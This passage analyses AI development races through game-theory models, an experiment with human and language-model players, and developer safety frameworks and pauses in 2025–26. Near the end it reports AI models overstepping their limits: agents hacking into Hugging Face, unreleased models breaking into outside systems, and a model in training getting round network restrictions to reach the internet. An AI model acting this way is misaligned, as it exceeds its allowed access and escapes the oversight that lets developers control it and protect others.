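With the original figures, copying teams spread when the risk is between 25 and 50 percent, even though two teams would earn more if both were reckless. Han and colleagues conclude that policy should encourage risk-taking in such cases. Choi and colleagues also found that firms competing to launch products can be too cautious to maximize their joint profit, but lost profit is a poor reason to encourage risk if most of the harm would fall on the public.

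Customers can also punish recklessness directly. In the model, a reckless team may be found out in any round, and then nobody uses its product and it earns nothing from the market that round. If the chance of this is 50 percent, teams that are always careful become more common even when there is no risk of disaster. The same chance hardly matters when the prize is much larger than market income, because a reckless team would lose a few units of that income but keep its lead in a race worth 100 per round.

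### A race in the laboratory

These models assume that teams choose or imitate strategies with high payoffs. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tested how people behave in a similar race. They recruited participants online, paired them at random and asked each to act as a company competing for technological supremacy.

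Every round, each player chose Safe, which moved them one step forward, or Unsafe, which moved them 1.5 steps. Unsafe also paid more immediately. If both players chose Safe, each got 1 unit, and if both chose Unsafe, each got 2. If they chose differently, the unsafe player got 2.4 and the safe player got 0.6. The race lasted at least five rounds, with a 20 percent chance of ending after the fifth and each later round, so it lasted nine on average. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 units, worth £2, and tied players shared them.

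Only a player who won or tied could suffer a setback, which wiped out all of that player's earnings from the race. The probability of a setback was the fraction of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group. Because the prize was so large compared with the round payoffs, the game was much closer to a milestone race than to a contest for sales.

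The table shows what players could expect to earn in total if they stuck to one choice, and how often participants chose Unsafe after the first round:

| Maximum risk | Both always safe | Both always unsafe | Unsafe against safe | Safe against unsafe | Participants' unsafe choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61 | 109 | 5 | 64% |
| 60% | 59 | 27 | 49 | 5 | 56% |
| 90% | 59 | 7 | 12 | 5 | 56% |

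At 10 percent, a player restricted to these two strategies should always choose Unsafe. At 60 and 90 percent, each player should match the other's strategy, and both do far better if both are safe. Participants who could lose nearly everything still chose Unsafe more than half the time.

A player could also do very well by choosing Unsafe just once. Suppose the maximum risk is 90 percent and one player always chooses Safe. In a nine-round race, an opponent who chose Unsafe only in the first round would finish half a step ahead and take the whole prize, unless a setback occurred. The chance of a setback would be 10 percent, and the opponent would expect about 99 units instead of 59. Always choosing Safe is therefore not an equilibrium at any of the three risk levels once players can use strategies like this.

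Fernández Domingos and Han had preregistered their main hypotheses, recording them publicly before collecting the data. They expected people to play more safely when the maximum risk was 90 percent than when it was 60 percent, but found no difference. They also expected participants' attitudes to risk, measured by a choice among six gambles, to affect how often they chose Unsafe, but the data did not support this either.

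The researchers added the 10 percent level after many participants had behaved differently from the original model's predictions. Unsafe choices were significantly more common at this level, but the comparison is weak because those participants played in a later wave and 69 percent of them came from South Africa, compared with 23 percent of the group at 60 percent. The difference was no longer statistically significant once the researchers controlled for nationality and other characteristics.

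The study analyzed 338 of the 471 people recruited. Most of the others ran out of time or failed a comprehension test before the race. The 338 had passed the test and could see their accumulated risk on screen in every round, so ignorance of the rules probably doesn't explain so much unsafe play. They may still have found it hard to work out how much the risk was worth in money.

### The rival's last move and falling behind

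The main hypotheses were not supported, so Fernández Domingos and Han looked for other patterns in 2,888 decisions. A participant was more likely to choose Unsafe if the rival had just done so. In a simple version of the analysis, the odds were about 2.4 times as high. People often copy a rival's last move in other repeated games too, even in experiments with a fixed number of rounds, where the unravelling argument predicts they will cheat from the start.

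This pattern could also arise without either player responding to the other, since two impatient people who happen to meet will both often choose Unsafe. The result is weaker when the analysis allows each pair its own general tendency toward unsafe play. For a participant whose last move was safe, the odds of choosing Unsafe are then about 1.3 times as high after the rival plays Unsafe as after the rival plays Safe, and the difference falls just short of statistical significance.

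The paper takes its title from the effect of falling behind, but the evidence for that effect is even weaker. In the most detailed analysis, each step of lead reduced the odds of choosing Unsafe by about a quarter, but only when both players had just chosen Safe. This result is barely statistically significant, and it loses significance when the participant's first move is excluded. Participants whose own last move was unsafe tended to play Unsafe more often the further ahead they were.

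Position in the race is also hard to separate from past behavior, because choosing Unsafe is how a player gets ahead. Human winners chose Unsafe 16 percentage points more often than losers. A better test would give some players a head start at random and measure how both groups reacted. This experiment provides only weak evidence that laggards take more risks, though the idea is plausible.

Fernández Domingos and Han also compared the results with a model in which players imitate successful strategies. When the imitators respond strongly to payoffs, the model predicts almost universal unsafe play at maximum risks of 10 and 60 percent, and almost none at 90 percent. People showed no such drop. The model fits their behavior best when the imitators hardly respond to payoffs, which suggests the incentives in these formulas explain only a small part of what people did.

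All the groups faced a rival with the same reason to race, so the experiment does not measure how much competition reduces safety. Hill and Stein's experiment with structural biologists is better evidence on that question, because they varied the chance of having a rival. The laboratory race also penalized only the winner. At a maximum risk of 90 percent, a player who stayed half a step behind a reckless rival could expect about 17 units, while the rival could expect 12. Staying behind would not protect a player in a race where the winner's disaster harmed everyone.

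### The same race with language models

Pham, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, repeated the two-player game with seven language models, each playing against a copy of itself. They first reran the analysis of the human data and got almost identical results. This confirms the original calculations but adds no new evidence about people, because the participants are the same.

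The language models differed widely in how often they chose Unsafe over the first five rounds. The rate was 17 percent for GPT-5-nano, 22 percent for Claude Sonnet 5 and 33 percent for Claude Opus 5. GPT-5.4-nano, at 54 percent, was close to the human average of 56 percent. The three Gemini models ranged from 73 to 83 percent.

The models also responded differently to risk. Gemini 3 Flash chose Unsafe every time when the maximum risk was 10 percent and about 54 percent of the time when it was 90 percent. GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe between 12 and 15 percent of the time at all three risk levels. Claude Opus 5 nearly always chose Unsafe at the lowest risk and almost never at the highest, which was much closer to the best strategy given the payoffs than human behavior was.

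Players with similar averages could play very differently. Pham and colleagues sorted the sequences of moves into eleven common patterns and found human examples of all eleven, while 95 percent of GPT-5-nano's games fell into three. In a statistical model of human choices, the rival's last move accounted for 48 percent of the predictive weight. The figure was 51 percent for Claude Sonnet 5 but only 4 percent for GPT-5-nano, whose choices depended more on the gap between the players.

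It isn't clear how well these systems understood the race. Pham and colleagues tested a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. It recalled the rules correctly 97 percent of the time, but updated the state of the race correctly only 22 percent of the time and calculated expected payoffs correctly only 17 percent. The seven main models did not take this test, so their results may reflect better understanding or simple habits that happen to suit the game.

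Instructions about risk affected how the language models played far more than taste for risk affected how people played. Pham and colleagues told some models that they represented an executive with a particular attitude to risk. Moving from the most cautious description to the boldest raised unsafe play by 50 to 98 percentage points. The human participants' taste for risk, measured by a gamble they chose beforehand, was almost unrelated to how they played. But a description in a prompt is closer to an order than to a personal preference, so this comparison doesn't show that language models care more about risk than people do.

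Pham and colleagues also ran races with three, four and five players, using two of the models. GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 16, 27 and 22 percent of the time, respectively, and GPT-5.4-nano chose it 84 to 87 percent of the time. In Han and colleagues' theory, recklessness spreads more easily in larger groups. These races are a poor test of that prediction because there were only ten for each combination of model, risk level and group size, and adding players also changed the payoffs in each round.

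## Competition without a finish line: the Fudenberg and Koh model

A race to a milestone ends when somebody wins. In the Lawfare commentary *The AI Race Isn't Real* (2026), Arbel and Tokson argue that AI has no such finish line and give several examples of a leader's progress helping its rivals. Google published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017, and OpenAI used it to overtake Google. OpenAI said little about how it built o1, its first reasoning model, but the release in September 2024 showed competitors that the approach worked. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, released its own reasoning model four months later. Rivals can also train their models on a leader's outputs. Anthropic reported that three Chinese developers had done this, using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with its models.

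Arbel and Tokson mention that leaders in stealth aircraft and the most advanced chip-making machines have stayed ahead for decades because their factories and manufacturing skill are hard to copy. They think AI methods spread more easily.

The main reply is that automated research could make one lead decisive. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, describe a loop in which AI systems develop better AI systems, which then do the research faster. They calculate that progress would become ten times as fast within about a year and a half if AI did all of this research, past rates of return continued and nothing else held it back. A developer six months behind the leader would then be missing five years of progress at today's pace.

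Arbel and Tokson answer that returns to research usually diminish and that chips and electricity will eventually limit growth, so rivals will catch up soon after they automate their own research. Chan and colleagues list similar obstacles and call their evidence preliminary. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports interviews with 25 leading researchers, who disagreed about whether an intelligence explosion is possible.

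Part of the disagreement is about what a leader could do with a temporary advantage. Arbel and Tokson say that a country could win a military AI race for good only by conquering its rival, destroying the rival's ability to do AI research or threatening it into submission. If a leader could and would do one of these things during a six-month lead, the race has a finish line, even if the follower would otherwise have caught up.

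### Speed, safety and profit

In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh model competition that goes on forever unless a disaster stops it. Two firms choose at every moment how fast to develop their AI, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (full speed). Safety, which covers research on controlling AI and the readiness of institutions, advances at a fixed rate g, slower than full speed.

The more capable firm's AI poses no danger while its capability is at or below the level that safety has reached. Above that level, it creates a risk of disaster, which may grow as the gap widens. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits. A pause does not remove the danger immediately, because the AI that already exists remains too capable until safety catches up.

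Each firm earns profit continuously, at the rate

exp(aA − bB)

where A is its own capability and B is its rival's. The numbers a and b measure how much a firm gains from its own progress and loses from its rival's. Suppose a is 0.3, b is 0.1 and a unit of capability is what a firm can develop in a year at full speed. One more unit raises a firm's profit by about 35 percent, and one more unit for its rival lowers it by about 10 percent. If both firms advance by one unit, each earns about 22 percent more. Neither firm ever wins, and both get richer as the technology improves.

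Now suppose that safety advances at half of full speed, so g is 0.5, and that the firms discount the future at 30 percent a year. Both start exactly at the safety boundary. If they pace, which means developing only as fast as safety advances, their profits grow at 10 percent a year and there is no risk. With r as the discount rate, pacing is worth

1 / (r − g(a − b))

or 5 times a firm's current annual profit. If both race at full speed instead, their profits grow at 20 percent a year but they face a hazard, h. Racing is worth

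1 / (r − (a − b) + h)

if the hazard is constant. That comes to 6.7 times current profit at a hazard of 5 percent a year, and 3.3 times at 20 percent. The two choices are worth the same at 10 percent.

At a hazard of 5 percent, the firms would choose to race even if they decided together. They would face a 39 percent chance of disaster within ten years and certain disaster eventually, but they discount the future so heavily that they would still prefer faster growth. The firms' payoffs leave out harm to everyone else. Fudenberg and Koh note that firms would find pacing easier to sustain if they bore some of that harm.

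### Three levels of danger

What two firms would choose together is not always what each will do alone. Fudenberg and Koh find two cutoffs for the hazard:

(1 − g)(a − b) and (1 − g)a

In the example these are 10 and 15 percent a year. The lower cutoff is the point at which racing and pacing are worth the same, but the upper one does not appear in that comparison. The table gives a case from each range, with values in years of current profit:

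| Hazard per year | Value if both pace | Value if both race | Possible equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5.0 | 6.7 | Racing only |
| 12% | 5.0 | 4.5 | Racing or pacing |
| 20% | 5.0 | 3.3 | Pacing only |

Below 10 percent, pacing cannot last. A firm that races from a tie gets at least the value of mutual racing, whatever its rival does, because the rival can't develop faster than the firm can. That value is more than the firm would get from pacing.

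Between 10 and 15 percent, both firms prefer pacing, but a firm that expects its rival to race regardless will race too. If it slowed down, it would fall behind, and its rival would soon push the technology into the dangerous range anyway. The gain from racing can be small. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, which uses different numbers, a firm slightly ahead of a rival that always races gets a payoff of 0.345 by racing too and 0.340 by slowing down until the rival catches up. This middle range is a stag hunt, like the one in the debate about pausing superintelligence. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind seemed to describe a similar position in January 2026, when he said he thought he would support a pause if every competitor joined it.

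Above 15 percent, racing no matter what is no longer an equilibrium. A firm ahead at the safety boundary would do better by slowing down for a while, even if its rival kept racing, because it could avoid all risk until the rival caught up. Fudenberg and Koh call this range "pacing only", but their result compares only two strategies and does not rule out every other pattern of racing and pausing.

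If the hazard rises as the firms get further ahead of safety, the cutoffs apply to an "effective hazard", the constant hazard that would make racing worth the same. In the example, a hazard that starts at zero and rises by 4 percentage points per year of racing has an effective value of about 13 percent, so either outcome is possible. If it rises by 2 points a year, the effective value is about 8 percent and the firms race. The effective hazard is higher for more patient firms, because they care more about the later, more dangerous years.

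Danger encourages restraint in this model, so making AI less dangerous can increase the risk. If a new safeguard cut the hazard from 12 to 6 percent without making safety advance any faster, two firms that had been pacing without risk would start to race and face a 6 percent hazard. Faster safety progress makes pacing easier to sustain. If g rose from 0.5 to 0.8, the cutoffs would fall to 4 and 6 percent, and firms could sustain pacing at a hazard of 5 percent.

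### When safety is already behind

Firms that have already gone well past the safety boundary may keep racing even when the hazard is high. To return to safety they have to pause, and they face the hazard throughout the pause. With a hazard of 20 percent, two tied firms will pause if they are less than about 0.8 years of full-speed development beyond the boundary, which means a pause of up to 1.6 years. Beyond that point they race forever. With a hazard of 12 percent, the limit is only about 0.2 years. An agreement to pace development that firms would have kept early on may therefore fail if they adopt it late.

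A large lead can also prevent pacing. In Fudenberg and Koh's pacing strategy, the follower races until it catches up, since its progress adds no danger while it is behind. A leader that slows down therefore gives up its lead. With a hazard of 12 percent, a leader at the safety boundary slows down if the follower is less than about 1.2 years of full-speed development behind. With a larger lead, it prefers to stay ahead and accept the risk. With a hazard of 20 percent, a leader at the boundary slows down however far ahead it is.

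This differs from Armstrong and colleagues' model, where a longer lead makes the leader more careful. In that model, the leader needs to stay ahead only until the finish, so it can spend any extra lead on safety. Without a finish, a leader earns more for as long as it stays ahead, and any reduction in its lead costs it money.

### How the threat of a race keeps firms pacing

Firms can sustain pacing by threatening to race forever after any departure from it, as in a simple repeated game. Fudenberg and Koh show that when the hazard never exceeds the upper cutoff, this threat works if and only if pacing is worth at least as much as racing. The threat is credible because, at those hazards, racing is a firm's best response to a rival that races.

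At a hazard of 12 percent, if a firm breaks away, its rival responds immediately, so the firm gets a payoff of about 4.5 instead of 5. In Han and colleagues' milestone race, retaliation came too late because a team that was half a step ahead took the whole prize. In the Fudenberg and Koh model, a half-year lead raises a firm's profit by only about 5 percent compared with a tie. The model also has no final round, so restraint can't unravel backward from a last chance to cheat.

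If the firms are patient enough, they can sometimes use such threats to support a less safe arrangement than pacing, in which they take turns, one racing while the other waits. Fudenberg and Koh show that both can earn more this way than by pacing, even though they spend some time in the dangerous range. Successful cooperation between developers would therefore not always be good for the public.

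### Hidden capabilities

AI companies use their models internally before releasing them, so a rival may not know how advanced those models are. Fudenberg and Koh add a fixed delay between developing a model and deploying it. Until deployment, rivals can't see the model and it brings neither profit nor risk.

A delay lets a firm race in secret and build a lead before its rival responds. In the example, a one-year delay gives the firm a lead of half a year of full-speed development, because its rival is still pacing. The rival then races too but never catches up. At a hazard of 12 percent, the lead raises the value of breaking away from about 4.5 to 4.75, still less than the 5 that pacing is worth. Pacing fails when the delay is longer than about 2.4 years.

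The longest delay that pacing can survive depends heavily on the hazard:

| Hazard per year | Longest delay |
|---|---|
| 10.5% | 6 months |
| 12% | 2.4 years |
| 14% | 7.5 years |
| 15% or more | Any |

At a hazard of 15 percent or more, a firm would pace even if its rival never found out that it had raced, so it doesn't need the threat of retaliation. But when there is a delay, both firms racing is also an equilibrium at every hazard, under the less demanding definition that Fudenberg and Koh use for this case. If a firm expects a rival that is level with it to race whatever happens, slowing down would not make either of them safer.

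These delays depend on the invented values of a and b and on the assumption that an undeployed AI model does nothing. So although they look long compared with the months that developers usually take to release a model, they are weak evidence that secrecy is a minor problem. Chan and colleagues describe how OpenAI's internal agents hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, so an AI model can do harm before its release. It can also do AI research, which would let a firm that raced in secret pull away faster than Fudenberg and Koh's model allows.

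Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms could benefit from committing to reveal their internal progress, for instance by giving outside evaluators a permanent place inside the company. Chan and colleagues want governments to consider requiring standard reports on how far companies have automated their research, because outsiders might not otherwise notice the automation. Disclosure helps in Emery-Xu and colleagues' model too, unless the race is decisive.

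The leaks that Arbel and Tokson describe would make pacing easier. If a rival could copy everything a secret racer had developed as soon as the racer deployed it, the racer would lose its lead. By a rough calculation, pacing at a hazard of 12 percent could then survive a delay of about 6.3 years instead of 2.4. Better security would make pacing harder, because it would let a firm that broke an agreement keep its gains.

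### Waiting for proof that a rival has stopped

Knowing more about a rival can also make restraint harder. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies firms that can stop developing but can't start again. Only further development is dangerous in this model, so the risk ends once both firms stop. News that a firm has stopped reaches its rival after a random delay.

If firms learn of a stop immediately and each knows the other is rational, they never race past a certain point. A firm left developing alone would choose to stop there, so each firm knows that if it stops, the other will stop at once. If firms learn of a stop slowly enough, racing until disaster also becomes an equilibrium. In one of the paper's numerical examples, this happens when the average delay is longer than 15 periods.

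The result changes if each firm suspects that its rival may be a type that never stops. In another of the paper's examples, each firm thinks there is only an 8 percent chance that its rival is rational. If news that a firm has stopped takes 3 periods on average to reach its rival, two rational firms can still stop together at an agreed time. If it takes 1.5 periods, they cannot, because each would rather keep going a little longer and wait for proof that the other has stopped. If it takes only half a period, a firm is willing to stop first, since a rational rival would soon follow.

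Better monitoring could therefore break an agreement before the monitoring was good enough to support a new one. This occurs only when trust is low, and only over a fairly narrow range. In the same example, the problem does not arise if a firm thinks its rival is at least 20 percent likely to be rational and the average delay is no more than about 2 periods.

### More than two firms

Both of Fudenberg and Koh's papers model two firms, while several companies in at least two countries are developing advanced AI. But the comparison between pacing and breaking away would be the same for any number of equal firms if profit depended on the average capability of a firm's rivals. In a footnote, *Racing to Ruin* also extends the argument about stopping together to more than two firms, as long as they all see each other stop.

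Trust is harder with more firms, however. If each rival is 90 percent likely to be willing to pace and their attitudes are independent, a firm with one rival can be 90 percent confident that everyone will pace, but a firm with four rivals can be only 66 percent confident. The firms also have to agree about the danger, because one that believed the hazard was 5 percent would race even if all the others believed it was 20 percent.

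A single holdout does less damage in this model than in a milestone race, because it takes only some of the other developers' profits and they can respond by speeding up.

### Safety progress that nobody pays for

In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, safety advances on its own, at the same rate whether the firms race or pause. The model therefore explains how fast firms develop AI, but not how much safety effort they choose. Actual AI developers do much of the safety research themselves and may need their most capable models to do it. If safety progress stopped whenever development did, two firms already past the boundary would gain nothing by waiting.

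If the firms had to pay for safety progress, each would be tempted to leave it to the other. Suppose extra research would raise g from 0.5 to 0.6. The value of pacing would rise from 5 to about 5.6 years of current profit for each firm. A firm deciding alone would pay at most about 0.6 years of current profit for the research, even though the two firms together would gain about 1.1.

A milestone race would make this worse by shifting resources from safety to speed. If that lowered g to 0.3, the cutoffs would rise to 14 and 21 percent, and at a hazard of 12 percent, firms that could have paced would race instead.

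Automated research could widen the gap between capability and safety even if it accelerated both. Suppose it made full-speed development ten times as fast but only doubled the rate of safety progress. Extended to this case, the formulas imply that the firms would prefer pacing only if the hazard were above 180 percent a year, a rate at which a disaster would occur in less than seven months on average. The hazard would probably rise too, but it would have to rise a great deal to offset the extra profit from racing.

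### Adding a prize

The model's most important assumption for a milestone race is that there is no decisive prize. In the example with a hazard of 12 percent and a one-year delay, a firm that breaks away in secret loses the equivalent of about three months' current profit. If its head start also raised its chance of winning a prize by ten percentage points, a prize worth two and a half years of current profit, after allowing for delay and the risk of disaster, would make cheating worthwhile. Developers that expect AGI to transform the economy presumably value it at far more than that.

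A prize also removes the threat of retaliation if a firm can reach the milestone before its rivals notice. A delay of a few months in noticing hardly matters in the original model, but it could decide the outcome if the milestone were an undeployed AI model.

A prize can change the result substantially. In Gan's calibration, which includes one, labs race at an average hazard of about 92 percent a year, far above the level at which firms pace in the example here, though the two models also differ in other ways.

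Rewarding a follower for holding back might work where threats don't. In *The IAEA Solution*, Stafford and Trager (2022) model a pact in which the follower gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. The pact can be self-enforcing, but when the rewards for being ahead are high, it prevents a race only if the gap between the rivals falls within certain ranges. The leader will also be reluctant to share knowledge if it expects the follower to use it to catch up.

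## What AI developers did about security and safety in 2025 and 2026

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have each published a safety framework, which sets out the precautions the company will take as its models become more dangerous. All three frameworks now account for rivals that take fewer precautions, roughly as one would expect from the race models. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic also paused or delayed training their most capable models, which is harder to reconcile with the simplest race models.

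### Promises that depend on rivals

Anthropic described the original version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, as a commitment not to train or deploy models that could cause catastrophic harm unless its precautions kept the risk acceptably low. This commitment applied whatever other companies did, but Anthropic dropped it when it rewrote the policy in February 2026. The July 2026 version (*Responsible Scaling Policy*, 2026) separates what the company will do regardless of its rivals from stricter recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it can't commit to following alone. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the old policy presented some of those recommendations as unilateral commitments.

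Anthropic cites a collective action problem. It argues that if one developer paused to improve its safety while others continued, the companies with the weakest protections would set the pace of development, and the developer that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic says this has not happened yet but is likely enough to prepare for.

The new policy contains promises that depend on what competitors do. The main ones cover "highly capable" models, which could replace the company's entire research staff at a competitive cost, or whose help has roughly doubled the pace of AI progress:

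| Situation when Anthropic has such a model, or soon will | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| No rival will have one soon | To delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead |
| Rivals have one or soon will, and all of them contain the risk | To match or exceed their precautions, and delay as long as that takes |
| Rivals have one or soon will, and some of them do not contain the risk | Nothing specific, though it would "strongly consider" a pause |

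Anthropic also promises to make a significant effort to copy any better precaution that a rival has adopted at a reasonable cost, but it does not promise to delay while it does so.

According to the models, a self-interested developer should make promises close to these. In the first row, Anthropic uses its lead to improve safety, as the leader does in Armstrong and colleagues' model. The second row is the cooperative outcome of a stag hunt. The third is a close race against a reckless rival, where the models predict the least care. The second promise also depends on "strong evidence" that rivals are careful, and Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in.

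The timing of the rewrite suggests another motive. On February 10, two weeks earlier, Anthropic (2026) had said that its newest model did not cross a threshold for automating AI research, but that it was becoming hard to rule this out with confidence. A promise to stop does little to restrict a developer while its models are far from dangerous. Anthropic changed its promise just as it might have started to restrict the company, which is when Gan's labs would also want to abandon a voluntary pledge. Anthropic also explains part of the change by saying that fixed lists of controls for future models had proved too rigid.

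A narrower clause in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) lets the company relax its requirements for one kind of danger if another developer releases a system that is highly dangerous in that way and lacks comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm what the rival has done and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and remain more protective than the rival. Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew criticism when OpenAI introduced it in April 2025.

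Suppose OpenAI's safeguards stop 95 percent of attempts at misuse, a second company's stop 90 percent and a third company's stop 50 percent. Criminals would already prefer the third company's model, so OpenAI could argue that relaxing its safeguards to 60 percent would add little risk. The second company could argue this too if it had the same clause. Neither could use the clause to go below the third company's 50 percent, so the least careful developer would set the minimum for everyone. In Polborn's 2025 model, every developer similarly matches the most reckless one.

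Google DeepMind applies the same reasoning to security. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) recommends a minimum level of security for each dangerous capability, but says the recommendations will work only if the entire field follows them. Google may accept a lower level if that matches the protection other companies give to similar models. This approach makes sense for the public, which gains little from one well-guarded model if thieves can steal an equally capable one elsewhere. But it leaves out the private benefit, since a company that guards its weights keeps its lead even if its rivals are careless. That may be one reason Google says its security may commonly exceed the recommended minimum.

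### The strongest security is for models that do research

The frameworks generally demand more security for models that can automate AI research than for models that could help someone build a known weapon. The levels in this table are the ones that RAND defined for model weights:

| | Help with biological or chemical weapons | Faster AI research | Fully automated AI research |
|---|---|---|---|
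| Google's recommendation | Level 2 with extra measures | Level 3 | Level 4 |
| Anthropic's recommendation | Protection from opportunistic theft for known weapons, about level 4 for new ones | About level 4 if AI progress doubles in speed | About level 4 |
| OpenAI's requirement | Its own "High" standard | Its own "High" standard | Halt development until it has set a standard |

Google's extra security measures are meant to protect against insiders and well-funded criminals. Frontier Risk's *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* describes these measures as a higher standard than before.

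In a milestone race, a developer would have the most to lose from theft just before or after it automated AI research, so it would want the best security then. The frameworks instead justify this security by the danger to the public. Google warns that a thief with a model that can automate AI research could quickly build much more powerful models, which society might be unable to defend against. Both reasons lead to the same security levels, so the levels alone don't reveal whether a company is trying to protect the public or its own lead.

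Google openly weighs security against speed. It acknowledges that states might want to steal a model that is very good at cyberattacks, but concludes that the "costs to innovation" of stronger protection are probably not justified because defenders can also use AI. For models that could fully automate research, it accepts slower innovation but insists that the whole field must adopt the same protection. In the earlier example of two labs dividing a budget between speed and security, each lab would also protect itself better under a common rule than alone.

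Anthropic recommends that developers defend against the strongest likely attackers not bound by a credible safety regime, and says that companies within such a regime need not treat one another as threats to their model weights. This would reduce the need for security, and would save money if the only danger were a catastrophe. But it overlooks commercial motives, since a rival could follow every safety rule and still want to steal a better model.

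Security also starts earlier than most other precautions. OpenAI requires security controls while it develops a model that reaches its "High" threshold, but it requires most safeguards against misuse only before release. For its AI research category, the framework's table lists only security controls at this level. Google's safeguards against misuse apply only to external deployment, whereas its security measures also cover internal use and further development. The frameworks therefore protect a developer's lead throughout the race but protect the public mainly at launch. An innocent explanation is that thieves can steal a model as soon as it exists, but customers can misuse it only once they have access. This explanation leaves out the harm a model can do by itself before its release, as OpenAI's experience in 2026 showed.

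Anthropic has promised to keep its existing protections, known as ASL-3, whatever its rivals do. Its October 2024 plans for them included requiring more than one person to authorize access to model weights, planting fake weights to detect intruders and sweeping its offices for listening devices. In May 2025 it narrowed the standard so that it no longer covered sophisticated insiders or insiders working for a state. It argued that the main danger at that stage came from large numbers of people using a model without safeguards, and that this was more likely to happen through a trick that defeated the safeguards than through theft.

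That is a reasonable argument about biological weapons, but it does not address a rival that bribes an employee. The change also meant that the company was not formally required to adopt some of the most disruptive measures. By April 2026 Anthropic had started several "moonshot" research projects on defending against the best-funded attackers. This research costs less than working under those defenses now, and it could reduce the number of years that RAND expects a developer to need to put them in place.

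### OpenAI pauses training

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's unreleased models broke into outside systems during testing. In early August, OpenAI said that Astra, a model it was preparing, might have reached "Critical" cyber capabilities, the highest danger level in its safety framework. It halted any internal work on Astra that did not meet new security requirements. On August 18, Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the company had changed several safety practices and was rewriting the framework. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) added that OpenAI had paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, training in which a model learns from the results of its own attempts.

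The run restarted on August 28. On September 1, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that Astra met the Critical threshold, meaning that with the right tools it could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. Two days later, OpenAI began releasing Astra to selected customers, with restrictions and stronger safeguards.

OpenAI said in its 2025 framework that it would halt development of a Critical model until it had specified suitable safeguards. It did halt some of the work and strengthen its safeguards, but it was also setting the standard for resuming while a delay was costing it money. An outside body might have set the same standard, but the sequence of events doesn't show whether it would have.

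A second pause followed within weeks. On September 20, a model in training got around OpenAI's network restrictions and gained limited internet access. According to ITHome's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days. It also shelved the planned October release of a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorized limits in internal tests.

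In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out the company's precautions. After the Hugging Face break-in in July, OpenAI rebuilt its research systems to keep training environments off the live internet. It also requires more evidence of good behavior throughout training, and ITHome reports that this will slow releases. A new "control room" can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order, which should make future pauses easier to carry out.

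Fudenberg and Koh's model fits this episode fairly well. Firms in the model race when the hazard is low and slow down when it is high, and the incidents gave OpenAI good reason to think the hazard was higher than it had believed. A pause in the model also lasts only until safety catches up, as OpenAI's did. In Choi and colleagues' model, firms likewise withdraw a product once an accident reveals that it is unsafe. By contrast, in the original Armstrong model, a leader with a close rival would lose the race by adding any precautions.

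OpenAI also had reasons to pause that have little to do with competition. A company whose software breaks into other people's systems may face lawsuits and government investigations, and another incident during training would have made both worse. A model that could escape its test environment might also have damaged OpenAI's own systems or leaked its secrets. These harms would have fallen on OpenAI itself, so it would have wanted to avoid them even if it cared nothing about harm to the public. The pauses show that a developer will stop for a week or two after a serious warning, but they are weak evidence about whether it would stop for a year.

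### Anthropic delays its next model

Anthropic announced a longer delay on November 30. It postponed the pretraining of its next model from November to January. Pretraining is the first and most expensive stage of training. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes an essay in which Dario Amodei says the company wanted at least six more weeks to improve the security of the model's weights and the model's alignment, meaning how reliably it behaves as intended. He says that no incident prompted the delay.

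*Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical employees from capabilities to projects that included alignment. This shifted effort directly from speed to safety, and firms in Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model choose between the two.

Amodei calls a six-week delay very substantial in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic led by three months, the delay would use up almost half of its lead. But in Gan's model, arriving a month later reduces a self-interested lab's expected payoff by only about 2.75 percent, so six weeks would reduce it by about 4 percent. A company might accept that loss for a modest reduction in the danger to itself, or to stop a thief from taking the finished model.

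Anthropic's promises about rivals don't seem to have required the delay. They apply to models that can automate its research or have doubled the pace of progress. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a skeptical blog post, quotes the company saying that AI can't yet build its own successor. Anthropic therefore did more than its written policy required, even though rivals were close behind and it had no assurance that they would wait. This is evidence against the simplest reading of the February rewrite, that the company would slow down only if everyone else did.

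The delay fits the argument for early security better than it fits any model of safety. A developer that secures its systems before training avoids a period in which a valuable model is poorly protected. Anthropic's October prospectus for a public share offering seems to support this reading. According to Tech Trenches, the prospectus disclosed that the company had delayed training for more than a month to protect the weights from theft. The November essay gives alignment as a second reason for the delay.

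Tech Trenches suspects that the share sale explains more. Anthropic filed the prospectus on October 26 and started trading on November 19, and Amodei published his essay 11 days later. The prospectus listed the delay among the risks to investors, because safety measures could slow the company relative to competitors. The essay presented the same delay as leadership on safety. Anthropic's shares rose about 7 percent that day, but index funds had to buy them at the same time, so the rise may be weak evidence of what investors thought of the delay.

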